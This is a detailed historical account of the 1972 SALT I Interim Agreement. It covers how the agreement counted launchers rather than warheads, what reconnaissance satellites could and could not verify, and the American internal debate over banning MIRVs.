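# Launcher counting in SALT I and the warhead buildup it permitted

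## What the 1972 Interim Agreement counted

The Interim Agreement of 1972 was the first in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). For five years it froze the number of launchers each side had for these missiles. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and in the following years both countries added warheads to their missiles while the total number of launchers hardly changed. The case has some bearing on current proposals to restrain AI by limiting computing power, which also aim to control one thing by counting another.

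### The weapons

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in a hardened underground silo. Its rocket stages burn for the first few minutes of flight, and the payload then coasts through space to its target. The negotiators defined "intercontinental" as a range greater than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, about 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies the same way but is launched from a tube in a submarine's hull.

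The agreement counted launchers, not missiles. A launcher is the silo or tube that holds and fires one missile, and a country can own more missiles than launchers.

A reentry vehicle is the heat-shielded body that carries one nuclear warhead down through the atmosphere, so a count of reentry vehicles is also a count of warheads. Early missiles carried one each. A missile with multiple reentry vehicles (MRVs) releases several at a single target without aiming them separately. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) can each go to a different target, so one missile can threaten several places. The difference can be hard to establish from outside. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, a secret estimate from October 1972, describes a dispute of several years among American analysts over whether the three reentry vehicles on one version of the Soviet SS-9 missile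 could go to separate targets.

Throw-weight is the mass a missile can deliver on its trajectory after its main stages burn out, and it limits how many warheads the missile can carry. One version of the SS-9 carried a single reentry vehicle of about 13,500 pounds (six tonnes). Designers could in principle divide a payload of that size among several smaller warheads.

The two governments negotiated limits on offensive missiles together with limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to destroy incoming warheads with radar-guided interceptor missiles.

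### The two forces in 1972

The number of Soviet launchers was growing, while the number of American launchers was not. According to the State Department's account, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, at some 200 a year, and Soviet submarine launchers quadrupled. By 1 October 1972, the CIA estimated, the Soviet Union had 1,527 operational ICBM launchers and 516 operational SLBM launchers. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs in 1967.

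The United States changed what its launchers carried. In March 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the Senate a breakdown by missile type, which Seik (1973) circulated to NATO staff in *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence*. The breakdown listed 230 silos for the new Minuteman III and 320 submarine tubes for the new Poseidon, including launchers still under conversion. Both missiles carried MIRVs, and together they took up 550 of the 1,710 American launchers, nearly a third. The older Polaris A-3 carried MRVs, and no operational Soviet submarine missile carried more than one reentry vehicle.

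### The text, article by article

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) has eight short articles and a one-page Protocol.

Article I forbids either side from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. An agreed statement let each side finish launchers already under active construction when the agreement was signed. The ban also ruled out moving a launcher, since a silo at a new site would count as an additional launcher. Article II forbids converting launchers for light or pre-1964 ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs, which in practice meant the SS-9 and its successors.

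Article III limited submarine launchers and modern missile submarines to the numbers operational and under construction at signature, plus any built as replacements for older launchers. The Protocol set the baselines at 656 launch tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. Each tube above those numbers had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a type first deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. Dismantling of the old launcher had to begin by the time the new submarine started its sea trials. The United States had 54 old Titan ICBMs it could replace, which would bring its total to 710 tubes. The Soviet Union had 209 launchers for its old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles, which accounts for all but one of the 210 tubes between its baseline of 740 and its maximum of 950.

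The agreement counted modern missiles on any submarine, but older missiles only on nuclear-powered ones. Moorer said this rule excluded about 60 Soviet launchers on diesel submarines.

Article IV, a single sentence, allowed "modernization and replacement" of missiles and launchers, subject to the agreement's other provisions. Most of the later growth in warheads came from changes this article permitted. The Department of State (1972) said openly that the agreement did not prohibit converting silos for Minuteman III or submarine tubes for Poseidon, in the letter that submitted the agreement to Nixon on 10 June 1972 for transmission to Congress.

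Under Article V, each side monitors the other's compliance with its own "national technical means" (satellites, radars and listening posts) and promises not to interfere with the other side's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The article provides for no inspectors. Article VI refers compliance questions to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, and Article VII commits both governments to keep negotiating.

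Article VIII set the term at five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. It also tied the agreement to the ABM Treaty, which the two leaders signed the same day. Both took effect on 3 October 1972. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date and allowed each country two ABM sites, with 100 interceptor launchers at each. An official American introduction to the *Interim Agreement* calls the offensive limits a "holding action", meant to complement the ABM Treaty and allow time to negotiate a better agreement. The head of the American delegation, Gerard Smith, had warned on 9 May that failure to reach such an agreement within five years could be grounds for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty.

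The Interim Agreement did not limit the number of warheads an offensive missile could carry. The same delegations accepted such a limit for defensive missiles in the ABM Treaty that same month. The treaty barred the parties from developing, testing or deploying an interceptor with more than one independently guided warhead, although neither side had yet equipped its interceptors that way.

### The ceilings and where the figures come from

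| | United States | Soviet Union | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, operational or under construction at signature | 1,054 | about 1,618 | American government statements; absent from the agreement |
| SLBM tubes before any replacement | 656 | 740 | Protocol |
| SLBM tubes after full replacement | 710 | 950 | Protocol |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 | Protocol |
| All launchers, before any replacement | 1,710 | about 2,358 | Sum of the first two rows |

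Replacement went one for one, so it moved launchers from land to sea and left the totals where they were.

Secondary accounts sometimes misstate the submarine figures. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's own history, gives the American ceiling as 744 tubes, but the Protocol sets it at 710.

Article I freezes ICBM construction but gives no launcher totals. The United States had 1,054 launchers in service and none under construction. The Soviet number is an American estimate. The State Department's letter put Soviet launchers, operational and under active construction, at "about 1,618". Moorer broke this down into 209 for the SS-7 and SS-8, 313 for the SS-9, and 1,096 for the smaller SS-11 and SS-13. He also reached the same total by adding some 60 small silos and 31 large ones, still unfinished, to the 1,527 launchers in operation in mid-1972. The CIA's October estimate mentions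 only 25 new large silos, which would give 1,612.

Many accounts give 1,607 instead. The likeliest source is data that the two governments agreed on for the next treaty, SALT II. The copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers and 950 submarine launchers on 1 November 1978. By then the Soviet Union had traded in its 209 old ICBM launchers to reach the submarine ceiling, and adding them back to the ICBM count gives 1,607. *SALT Treaties*, by the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, seems to draw on the same data, since it gives the Soviet side 2,348 launchers, which is exactly 1,398 plus 950. If this is right, Washington believed in 1972 that the number was 1,618, while the later agreed data imply 1,607. The gap of eleven is well under one per cent and made no strategic difference, but it does mean that the two sides had no exact agreed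 count of the launchers on the day they were frozen.

The Soviet submarine baseline was even less certain. American analysts counted 42 modern submarines in service or under construction. Soviet negotiators claimed 48, saying workers were assembling sections of the other six elsewhere. Moorer's table lists 710 of the 740 baseline tubes on modern submarines. Forty-two submarines with at most 16 tubes each could hold only 672, so the baseline fits the Soviet claim but not the American count.

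### What stayed outside the count

No article of the agreement mentions warheads, so both sides remained free to enlarge their forces by fitting MIRVs, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The agreement also did not limit accuracy, which determines whether a warhead can destroy a hardened silo or only a city. Moorer told the Senate that the agreement placed no significant constraint on the quality of missiles or launchers, apart from the size of silos.

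The agreement also excluded bombers, cruise missiles, and forward-based systems, which was the negotiators' term for the shorter-range American aircraft and missiles in and around Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

The agreement deliberately left out mobile ICBMs, which travel on trucks or trains. The United States wanted to ban them because they are hard to verify, but the Soviet Union objected to freezing a weapon that neither side had in 1972. On 20 May, six days before the signing, the American delegation dropped its proposal. It instead stated unilaterally that it would consider any deployment inconsistent with the objectives of the agreement, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to this.

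The Interim Agreement counted launchers, so it did not count missiles in storage. It also exempted launchers used for testing and training, though both sides agreed not to increase their number significantly.

### Why unequal ceilings seemed fair

The agreement left the Soviet Union with nearly 40 per cent more launchers than the United States. The Nixon administration had two main answers to complaints about this gap.

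One argument for the freeze was that it stopped the side that was building. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), a set of administration briefing notes, reports that the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern boats, with more than 1,000 missiles, within five years. The Protocol limited it to 62 boats and 950 missiles. The next American submarine could not be ready before 1978 or 1979, after the agreement had expired, so the United States gave up nothing it could have built in time. This argument is fair for submarines but weaker for ICBMs. The briefing notes acknowledge that the Soviet Union might not have intended to exceed its existing number of ICBMs, and the CIA judged in October that the large Soviet ICBM deployment programmes had already ended and that the next phase would bring better missiles.

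The other answer was that launchers were only part of the balance. According to Garthoff, the United States offset the Soviet lead in launchers with a significant advantage in bombers and forward-based systems, neither of which the agreement covered, and with a larger number of missile warheads, with MIRVs already entering service. The agreed data for 1978 still show 574 American heavy bombers against 156 Soviet ones. The Pentagon's history likewise explains the ceilings as allowing the Soviet Union more launchers in return for American leads in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy.

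Soviet negotiators disputed that the submarine terms favoured them. On 17 May their chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, said the arrangement only partly compensated for an imbalance, since Britain and France had missile submarines and the United States could use bases abroad. He claimed a right to build more Soviet submarines if the US allies enlarged their fleets. Smith rejected the claim on 24 May, and both men restated their positions on the day of the signing.

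American critics focused on throw-weight. In congressional testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), one witness objected that the agreement allowed the Soviet Union much higher levels of both launchers and payload. He called the case for it "promissory" because its supporters defended it chiefly by pointing to better agreements that might follow. The throw-weight objection was the more serious one because it undercut the administration's second answer, that the American lead in warheads made up for the Soviet lead in launchers. On that reasoning, the agreement was fair only while the warhead lead lasted, and it did nothing to preserve that lead. Moorer said in 1973 that warheads were the only measure of strategic offensive strength on which the United States was likely to stay ahead for the next five years, and that the Soviet Union, with its larger missiles,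 could narrow the gap considerably without violating the agreement.

Congress approved the agreement on 30 September 1972, but at the urging of Senator Henry Jackson it asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. American officials then disagreed about which levels to equalise. In 1974 Henry Kissinger and the National Security Council staff were still working mainly with numbers of launchers, MIRVed missiles and reentry vehicles, while the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, held that none of these measures was sufficient without rough equality in throw-weight.

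## What satellites could see and what they could not

Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, each government had to check the other's compliance from outside its borders, so the decision whether to limit launchers, warheads or throw-weight depended partly on what an outsider could observe. American analysts could count Soviet silos and submarine tubes almost exactly, and they could watch Soviet missile tests. But they could not tell how many warheads a missile carried once it was inside a closed silo.

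### Counting launchers from orbit

The Soviet Union restricted travel and foreign contacts so tightly that ordinary spying could not cover its weapons sites, according to the CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*. After losing a U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory on 1 May 1960, the United States could no longer photograph the country from the air, according to a background paper from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites.

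Satellites filled the gap within months. *Arms control and satellites*, by the historian Dwayne Day (The Space Review, 2022), describes them. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, exposed film and dropped it back to Earth in a capsule. Its cameras covered huge areas but picked out only large objects, such as buildings, submarines and tanks. From 1963 another satellite, GAMBIT, photographed a small number of chosen sites in much finer detail. In June 1971 the NRO first launched HEXAGON, which it had designed to combine CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's detail.

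To count silos, photo-interpreters searched the wide-area pictures for new excavation. An ICBM field needs roads, fences and support buildings as well as shafts, and Soviet engineers repeated their layouts from one field to the next. Once the interpreters had found a likely site, GAMBIT could photograph it in enough detail for them to measure the shaft and match it to a known type of missile. Later passes showed how construction was progressing. When the equipment had gone and the door was in place, analysts reclassified the silo from "under construction" to "operational". Because the silo could not move, they could check it again on any clear day.

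Silos also took a long time to build. In May 1969 Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), sent Kissinger the *NSSM-28 Report*, an interagency study of negotiating positions (Smith 1969). The report put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers under construction in mid-1969 at between 228 and 290. The Soviet Union was completing about 200 a year, which implies a typical construction time of roughly 14 to 17 months. Cloud or a failed satellite might therefore delay a silo's discovery but would rarely prevent it.

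American analysts could count the Soviet Union's modern missile submarines, even though submarines move, because they were built at a few known yards, chiefly Severodvinsk on the White Sea. Each boat of the new type had 16 missile tubes, with hatches along the deck, so analysts could multiply the number of hulls by 16. Smith's report lists six or seven of these boats for July 1969, and therefore 96 to 112 tubes. The number still being built was harder to establish because much of the work was done indoors. The report gives a range of 13 to 16, and the later disagreement over the Soviet submarine baseline also concerned unfinished boats.

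Verifying a freeze means establishing that nothing new has appeared, which is harder than establishing that something in a photograph exists. By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to state flatly that the Soviet Union had begun no new ICBM complexes in the previous twelve months, because they believed CORONA would have photographed any that existed.

The people who ran the satellites were more cautious about what the systems could do than the people who used the pictures. According to The Space Review, one NRO officer wrote during the negotiations that a colleague needed to "temper the optimism" about them. The optimism also depended on satellites that did not yet exist. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON to save money, and reversed the decision only after a CIA official pointed out that the American SALT proposals all assumed its photographs would be available.

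### Why the photographs did not show warheads

A missile's reentry vehicles sit under its nose cone, and the whole missile stands beneath a closed silo door or submarine hatch. The US Air Force planned to put Minuteman III, with its MIRVs, into existing Minuteman silos after altering only the inside, so each silo would look much the same from above as it had with a single-warhead missile.

*The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977) described as "nonexistent" the ability of national technical means to distinguish a MIRVed missile from a similar one with a single warhead, or to detect the replacement of one by the other. Robert Perry, a Rand Corporation analyst who had earlier written a classified history of American reconnaissance satellites, wrote the paper for a conference near London in May 1977. The NRO released its copy in June 2025. The paper offers no technical evidence for the judgement,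 which secrecy would have made difficult. But Smith's committee had also concluded, in a top-secret report eight years before Perry's paper, that the United States could not detect the deployment of MIRVs once the Soviet Union had developed them.

Analysts could not determine a missile's payload by measuring the missile or its silo from outside. American officials could state the dimensions of the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, but Perry noted that size reveals little about the number of warheads or their accuracy. To estimate warhead size from a missile's outer dimensions, an analyst has to assume how its designers divided the throw-weight.

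Satellites also left some doubt about which missile a silo held. The Soviet Union had 135 silos for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which were aimed mostly at western Europe. Smith's committee judged that if Soviet crews had replaced those missiles with ICBMs, the United States could not have detected the change with any confidence.

Short of inspection, one remedy was for the other side to help identify its MIRVed missiles. Perry cites a 1975 Rand study by Thomas Wolfe, which reported that Washington had accepted MIRVs on only some SS-18s after Moscow promised to display special MIRV-handling equipment beside their silos, where satellites could photograph it. This identified the missiles Moscow wanted to declare but could not prove that the silos without the equipment held single-warhead missiles.

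### Testing, production and deployment

Analysts had their best chance to learn about a missile's payload during flight tests, before the missile was deployed. A missile under test radios measurements of its performance to the ground so that its designers can find faults. American ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union intercepted these signals, known as telemetry, while ships and aircraft waited beneath the paths of the descending reentry vehicles. RHYOLITE, a satellite that entered orbit in June 1970, improved interception from space. Radars tracked the objects in flight. Analysts could use this information to work out how many reentry vehicles a missile had released, whether the section carrying them had changed course between releases, and how far apart they had come down.

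Good data did not always settle disputes, such as the one over the three-warhead SS-9. *Recent Tests of the Soviet SS-9*, a memorandum of November 1970, dates that version's first tests to mid-1968. By May 1969 Americans had observed seven successful flights, but Smith's committee still could not say whether Soviet designers were working towards independently targeted warheads.

Production was far harder to watch, because factories assemble missiles and warheads indoors. ACDA's administrative history of the 1960s lists research on how a country might secretly build a missile force despite a production limit, and on how to verify a limit on rocket engines. Smith's committee did not consider production limits for silo-based or submarine missiles, on the grounds that checking them would require intrusive inspection.

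The committee also said it preferred to count launchers rather than missiles because nobody could count missiles accurately and a country's striking power depended more on its launchers. That reasoning was sound for spare missiles, which are of little use without launchers, but it did not apply to warheads, which a country could add without building new launchers.

The committee's judgements on what the United States could check by its own means were as follows.

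| Possible limit | Judgement in May 1969 |
|---|---|
| Number of ICBM silos | High confidence, within close tolerances |
| Number of missile submarines and tubes | High confidence |
| Ban on mobile ICBMs | Detection by the time the Soviet Union had deployed some 100 to 300 |
| Ban on developing MIRVs for ICBMs | Detection at least a year before they entered service, if tests covered the full range |
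| Ban on developing MIRVs for submarine missiles | An even chance of missing the development |
| Ban on deploying MIRVs after development | No detection |

The difference between the rows on developing and deploying MIRVs explains why a MIRV ban was practical only for a short time. While a country still had to prove its design, a ban on flight tests would stop it from doing so, and the other side could see a violation. Once the tests were complete, the country could install MIRVed missiles in any number of existing silos out of sight, and a ban on further testing would not prevent this. The United States began its MIRV flight tests on 16 August 1968. It expected to have completed 14 of its 52 scheduled tests by 1 June 1969 and planned to have the first Minuteman IIIs in service a year later. American testing was therefore well advanced when the two governments exchanged proposals on MIRVs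 in 1970.

A ban on multiple-warhead tests was also hard to define. The obvious rule, forbidding any vehicle to release several objects in space, would have covered American spy satellites, which returned their film in capsules. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two capsules by late 1969, and HEXAGON would carry four. In an October 1969 memo quoted by The Space Review, Colonel Lew Allen explained the NRO's difficulty to the Joint Chiefs' adviser on the talks. Film capsules usually slow down much higher in the atmosphere than missile warheads do, but a country could test warheads of almost any weight and with a wide range of drag. Allen concluded that no observable feature distinguished capsules from warheads reliably enough for a verifiable ban.

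Perry doubted that tests would reveal everything even under a clear rule. A country that conducted its tests "artfully" might not disclose a missile's accuracy, range, throw-weight or ability to carry MIRVs. Full-range flights were desirable, but engineers could test the main subsystems without them. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA and ACDA official, had told the Senate in 1970 that no nation would replace reliable missiles with partly tested ones and then consider starting a nuclear war. Perry replied that both superpowers had already deployed missiles before they finished testing them, though he conceded that the Soviet military might refuse to take that risk with a secret weapon.

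Smith's report records a similar dissent from 1969. Some officials thought that a country could develop MIRVs without tests, or without tests that the United States could identify, although this would cost more and give the country less confidence in the result. The committee was highly confident that it would detect the long series of tests needed for MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos or able to reach widely separated targets. It still expected to identify work on a cruder system developed from the existing three-warhead SS-9, but with less warning.

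### From on-site inspection to national technical means

Inspectors could have looked inside the silos. From 1946 until 1970 the United States officially insisted that any arms agreement include some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was a pretext for espionage.

The Soviet objection to inspection was probably sincere, but it also suited Soviet interests. Perry quotes the journalist John Newhouse, who attributed it partly to a passion for secrecy and partly to how little Moscow stood to gain. The United States concealed few of its programmes, so Soviet inspectors would have learned little new there, while American inspectors in the Soviet Union would have learned a great deal. The Americans might not have accepted inspection of their own missiles either. Perry pointed out that, to check a MIRV ban, Soviet inspectors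 would have gone from silo to silo, tipping up nose cones and studying the fittings inside at close range. The two countries eventually allowed inspectors to count warheads on deployed missiles under the START treaty in the 1990s.

Satellites offered a way around the dispute once Moscow accepted them. In 1960 Soviet spokesmen still called it unlawful to collect intelligence by satellite. By July 1963 the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites to protect, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was suggesting to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in verifying a nuclear test ban.

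American policy changed more gradually. As early as 1965 some officials argued that the United States could verify a limit on launchers without inspectors. In 1967 and 1968 Washington told Moscow that it wanted to limit launchers rather than missiles, to simplify verification, and that it would place "maximum reliance on national means". Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly suggested something similar in October 1967.

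On 18 July 1968 the intelligence agencies issued SNIE 11-13-68, a 30-page special estimate of how well the United States could monitor certain limits on Soviet strategic weapons. According to Perry, Washington became privately willing to do without close inspection after that month, and in August officials agreed on a basic negotiating proposal. The agencies assessed the same capabilities again in NIE 11-13-69, the estimate Smith's committee referred to. The committee concluded that the United States had to be ready to rely solely on its own means of monitoring, and acknowledged that this could lead to a less comprehensive agreement than the country would ideally want. American negotiators kept asking for inspection until 1970, when the Soviet Union rejected it outright.

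The origin of the phrase "national technical means" is uncertain. Perry traces it to talks on a nuclear test ban in 1961, which used the wording "existing means of detection", and says it reached its final form in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That treaty has no clause on verification, so Perry must be wrong about the text, though negotiators may have used the phrase. Perry also attributes the word "technical" to the Soviet side, which fits the American documents of 1967 to 1969, where only "national means" appears.

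Article V of the Interim Agreement, which matches Article XII of the ABM Treaty almost word for word, does not mention spy satellites. The vagueness was useful to both governments, since neither publicly admitted operating them. The article protects a side's technical means from interference only if that side uses them in keeping with "generally recognized principles of international law". Soviet negotiators said in 1970 that they distinguished such means from espionage, and gave the U-2 flights as an example of espionage. They never made clear whether they objected to aircraft in their airspace or to the detail of the photographs, and according to Perry the American delegation did not press them.

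Some American officials wanted a formal statement that existing practices were legal. In February 1972 the Soviet delegation resisted, saying the article was sufficient. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, speculated that without a statement Moscow might one day challenge the satellites or the American listening posts in third countries.

The article's ban on deliberate concealment exempts current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The ban applies only to concealment that hinders the other side from checking compliance with the agreement. Because the agreement set no limit on warheads, hiding how many a missile carried did not by itself break the ban. American officials had discussed a ban on suppressing telemetry in 1969, but the agreement does not include one.

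## Why warheads were left out: verification limits and political choices

Neither side could have verified a limit on warheads once they were inside missiles, which is the usual explanation for why SALT I lacked one. But flight tests were much easier to observe, and from 1967 onwards American officials, senators and scientists proposed stopping MIRVs at the testing stage. Nixon's administration did not offer a ban until April 1970, and the Soviet Union was almost certain to reject its terms. Verification was one reason for this, but Nixon and his military advisers also wanted the weapon.

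### The first tests and the moratorium campaign

President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American archives to trace the dispute over it. Its supporters called MIRVs a hedge against the ABM system the Soviet Union was starting to build, since several warheads from each missile might overwhelm a defence that could stop one. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and the State Department opposed the programme because they expected the Soviet Union to respond with MIRVs of its own.

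In January 1967, two years before Nixon took office, State Department experts proposed that both countries stop testing new kinds of strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would require on-site inspection, although there was evidence that the United States could monitor such a ban without it.

The first MIRV flight test took place on 16 August 1968, within days of officials agreeing on a position for the coming talks. That position neither banned MIRVs nor expressly permitted them. Under instructions dated 24 August, the negotiators were to refer to Washington any specific Soviet proposal for a halt. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seem to have been open to a ban but avoided mentioning it because they expected the military to resist. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia then prevented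 the talks from starting, so the two men never had to decide whether to propose one. Garthoff, who worked on the American position, later argued that they would have proposed a complete ban on both MIRVs and ABMs.

Testing continued under Nixon, and by mid-June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and scheduled 21 more flights over the following year. A pause that spring would have stopped the series about a quarter of the way through. On 16 April Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium to the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a moratorium would limit his freedom to act. In June 45 members of Congress warned about finishing the tests, and the Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a Brooke resolution calling on both countries to suspend deployment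 of offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

### "Stop Where We Are"

Gerard Smith made the most ambitious proposal from inside the government. On 9 May 1969 he sent Secretary of State William Rogers a plan called "Stop Where We Are". Under the plan, both countries would stop building ICBM launchers and would forgo MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and further ABM systems. Smith argued that each side already had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack, and that the United States would no longer need MIRVs to penetrate Soviet defences if those defences stopped growing.

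Smith defended a broad agreement in July before the Review Group, an interagency committee that Kissinger chaired. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, he warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He also thought a broad ban would be easier to police. If all new missiles are banned, any sign of one is evidence of cheating, whereas under a narrow ban analysts must first establish which kind it is. Smith added that even a limited agreement would recognize Moscow as an equal, and that Washington should get more in return than a freeze on ICBMs.

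Nixon had already dismissed the plan in June as "a gimmick", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. He said it was useful for propaganda and that neither side would negotiate on it. He asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether a year without tests would bother him. Wheeler said it would, because the United States was not yet satisfied with its own MIRVs, while the Soviet Union might be satisfied with what it had tested. When Nixon asked why MIRVs mattered, Wheeler answered that they could strike more targets.

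Wheeler also doubted that the United States would detect every test, because Soviet engineers might try out the equipment on shorter-range missiles. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could deploy MIRVs in secret, while the United States could not.

These were real verification problems, but solving them would not have won over the Joint Chiefs. Their representative, General Royal Allison, said that controlling MIRV technology was "neither feasible nor desirable", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* for June. By July the Pentagon's civilian officials were willing to consider a MIRV ban under very strict conditions, which they were still trying to define, but the Joint Chiefs would not accept one under any conditions.

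The proposal had some support elsewhere in the administration. Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Laurence Lynn, both on Kissinger's staff, came to favour it. In a memo to Kissinger on 24 June 1969, Lynn considered what would happen if the Soviet Union put eight accurate warheads on each of 400 SS-9s, which ACDA thought possible by 1978. The resulting 3,200 warheads would far outnumber both the roughly 1,000 Minuteman silos and the few hundred interceptors planned to defend them. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, agreed two days later that a ban was in the American interest. By September he had changed his mind, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet ABM work closely enough.

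Nixon postponed the decision. At the end of June he told Smith to explore an agreement in "smaller bites", and in July he told him to find out what the Soviet Union wanted without presenting the full range of American options. Smith never had permission to propose "Stop Where We Are" to the Soviet delegation.

### From silence in Helsinki to the offers in Vienna

Nixon was more direct in a telephone call to Kissinger on 24 October 1969, saying that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Smith believed that Soviet concessions would depend on this issue. He wrote to Kissinger on 3 November that Moscow might regard a suspension of MIRV tests as the only adequate return for halting its missile construction.

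At a National Security Council meeting a week later, Smith estimated that MIRVs were about 70 per cent of the issue. Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative on the delegation, disagreed. According to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*, Soviet missiles had much more throw-weight, and Nitze feared that without MIRVs the United States could face a disadvantage of as much as three to one. He also opposed a test moratorium because engineers still needed to learn how nearby nuclear explosions would affect reentry vehicles and interceptors. Nitze preferred to reduce the missiles themselves. His plan allowed each side 500 ICBM launchers, with a limit of fifty cubic metres on volume, which would have restrained MIRVs indirectly.

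Nixon agreed at the meeting that the delegation had to be prepared to talk about MIRVs, but he then withheld permission to raise the subject. Neither delegation raised it before the preliminary talks in Helsinki ended on 22 December.

Officials had a few months to agree on a position for the next round, in Vienna. By then even supporters of a MIRV ban were willing to limit launchers first. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a memo of 13 March 1970, Spiers (1970) told his superiors at the State Department that a MIRV ban and very low ABM levels would serve American security best. But he did not ask for a decision before Vienna. He wanted the delegation to keep the option open and learn what the Soviets thought, while it sought a quick numerical limit that would stop the SS-9 buildup.

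Later that month Kissinger (1970), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, ordered officials to prepare four options. One allowed MIRVs and an ABM system on the scale of Nixon's Safeguard programme. Another allowed MIRVs but restricted ABMs to defending the two capitals or abolished them. A third combined those ABM limits with a ban on MIRVs, and the last cut missiles sharply but allowed MIRVs. The State Department and ACDA supported the MIRV ban option, the Joint Chiefs wanted the Safeguard option, and the rest of the Pentagon preferred the missile reductions.

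Garthoff wrote up the options in an 82-page paper within three days. The National Security Council discussed them on 8 April but, as Kissinger had advised, made no decision. On 11 April Nixon told the delegation that he favoured reductions. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, objected that the Soviet Union would never scrap so many newly built missiles. According to Kieninger, Nixon grew bored and left the choice to Kissinger, who selected the option that restricted ABMs and permitted MIRVs. This account is incomplete, because the American proposals in Vienna included both a MIRV ban and a schedule of reductions. The proposals would have frozen each side at 1,710 launchers, the existing American total, and then removed 100 a year for seven years.

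The two governments' offers on MIRVs differed as follows.

| | American offer | Soviet offer | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed | Mostly |
| Production | Allowed | Banned | No |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned | No |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused | |

The American offer favored the United States, which had nearly finished its tests. It could have kept manufacturing MIRVs and stored them, ready to install if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union had not begun testing a true MIRV, and the ban would have prevented it from developing one. The Soviets would also have had to admit foreign inspectors to their missile sites.

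Under the Soviet offer, Soviet engineers could have tested MIRVs until they caught up, while the United States would have abandoned a weapon it was about to deploy. The offer provided for no inspectors, so Packard's point about secrecy applied here too. Congress and the press would probably have exposed a secret American deployment, but Washington had no assurance that a Soviet one would be exposed.

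The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's White House office, say that in 1970 the United States wanted to limit testing and deployment because these were the most verifiable activities, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit production and deployment, which were essentially unverifiable. But both offers would have banned deployment, which was no easier to verify under one than under the other. The verifiable part was the flight-test ban, which only the American offer included.

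On 20 May 1970 Smith asked Washington for new instructions that would let him explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a member of the delegation, probably Garthoff, described one such request, which Washington refused. The delegation wanted to keep everything in the American offer, including inspection, and add a ban on production, so that the United States could not legally stockpile MIRVs while the Soviet Union was unable even to test one.

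### Whether the inspection demand was a pretext

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger attached on-site inspection to the MIRV ban offer so that the Soviet Union would refuse it. In his account, Congress wanted a ban, and the White House needed a proposal that appeared to offer one but would not lead to an agreement.

American officials had reason to expect a Soviet refusal. John McCloy, a veteran adviser on disarmament, told the July 1969 Review Group meeting that earlier administrations had pressed harder for inspection the more the Soviet Union resisted it. When they studied what inspection they would accept on American territory, they had found considerable reluctance, especially in Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission. Soviet resistance had spared them from having to decide whether to accept it, and had also brought them some credit.

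At the same meeting, Kissinger accepted that inspectors were important for a ban on deployment but asked whether a ban on testing needed them. Allison replied that it did, and that inspectors would also be needed for other doubtful cases, such as MRVs and submarine construction.

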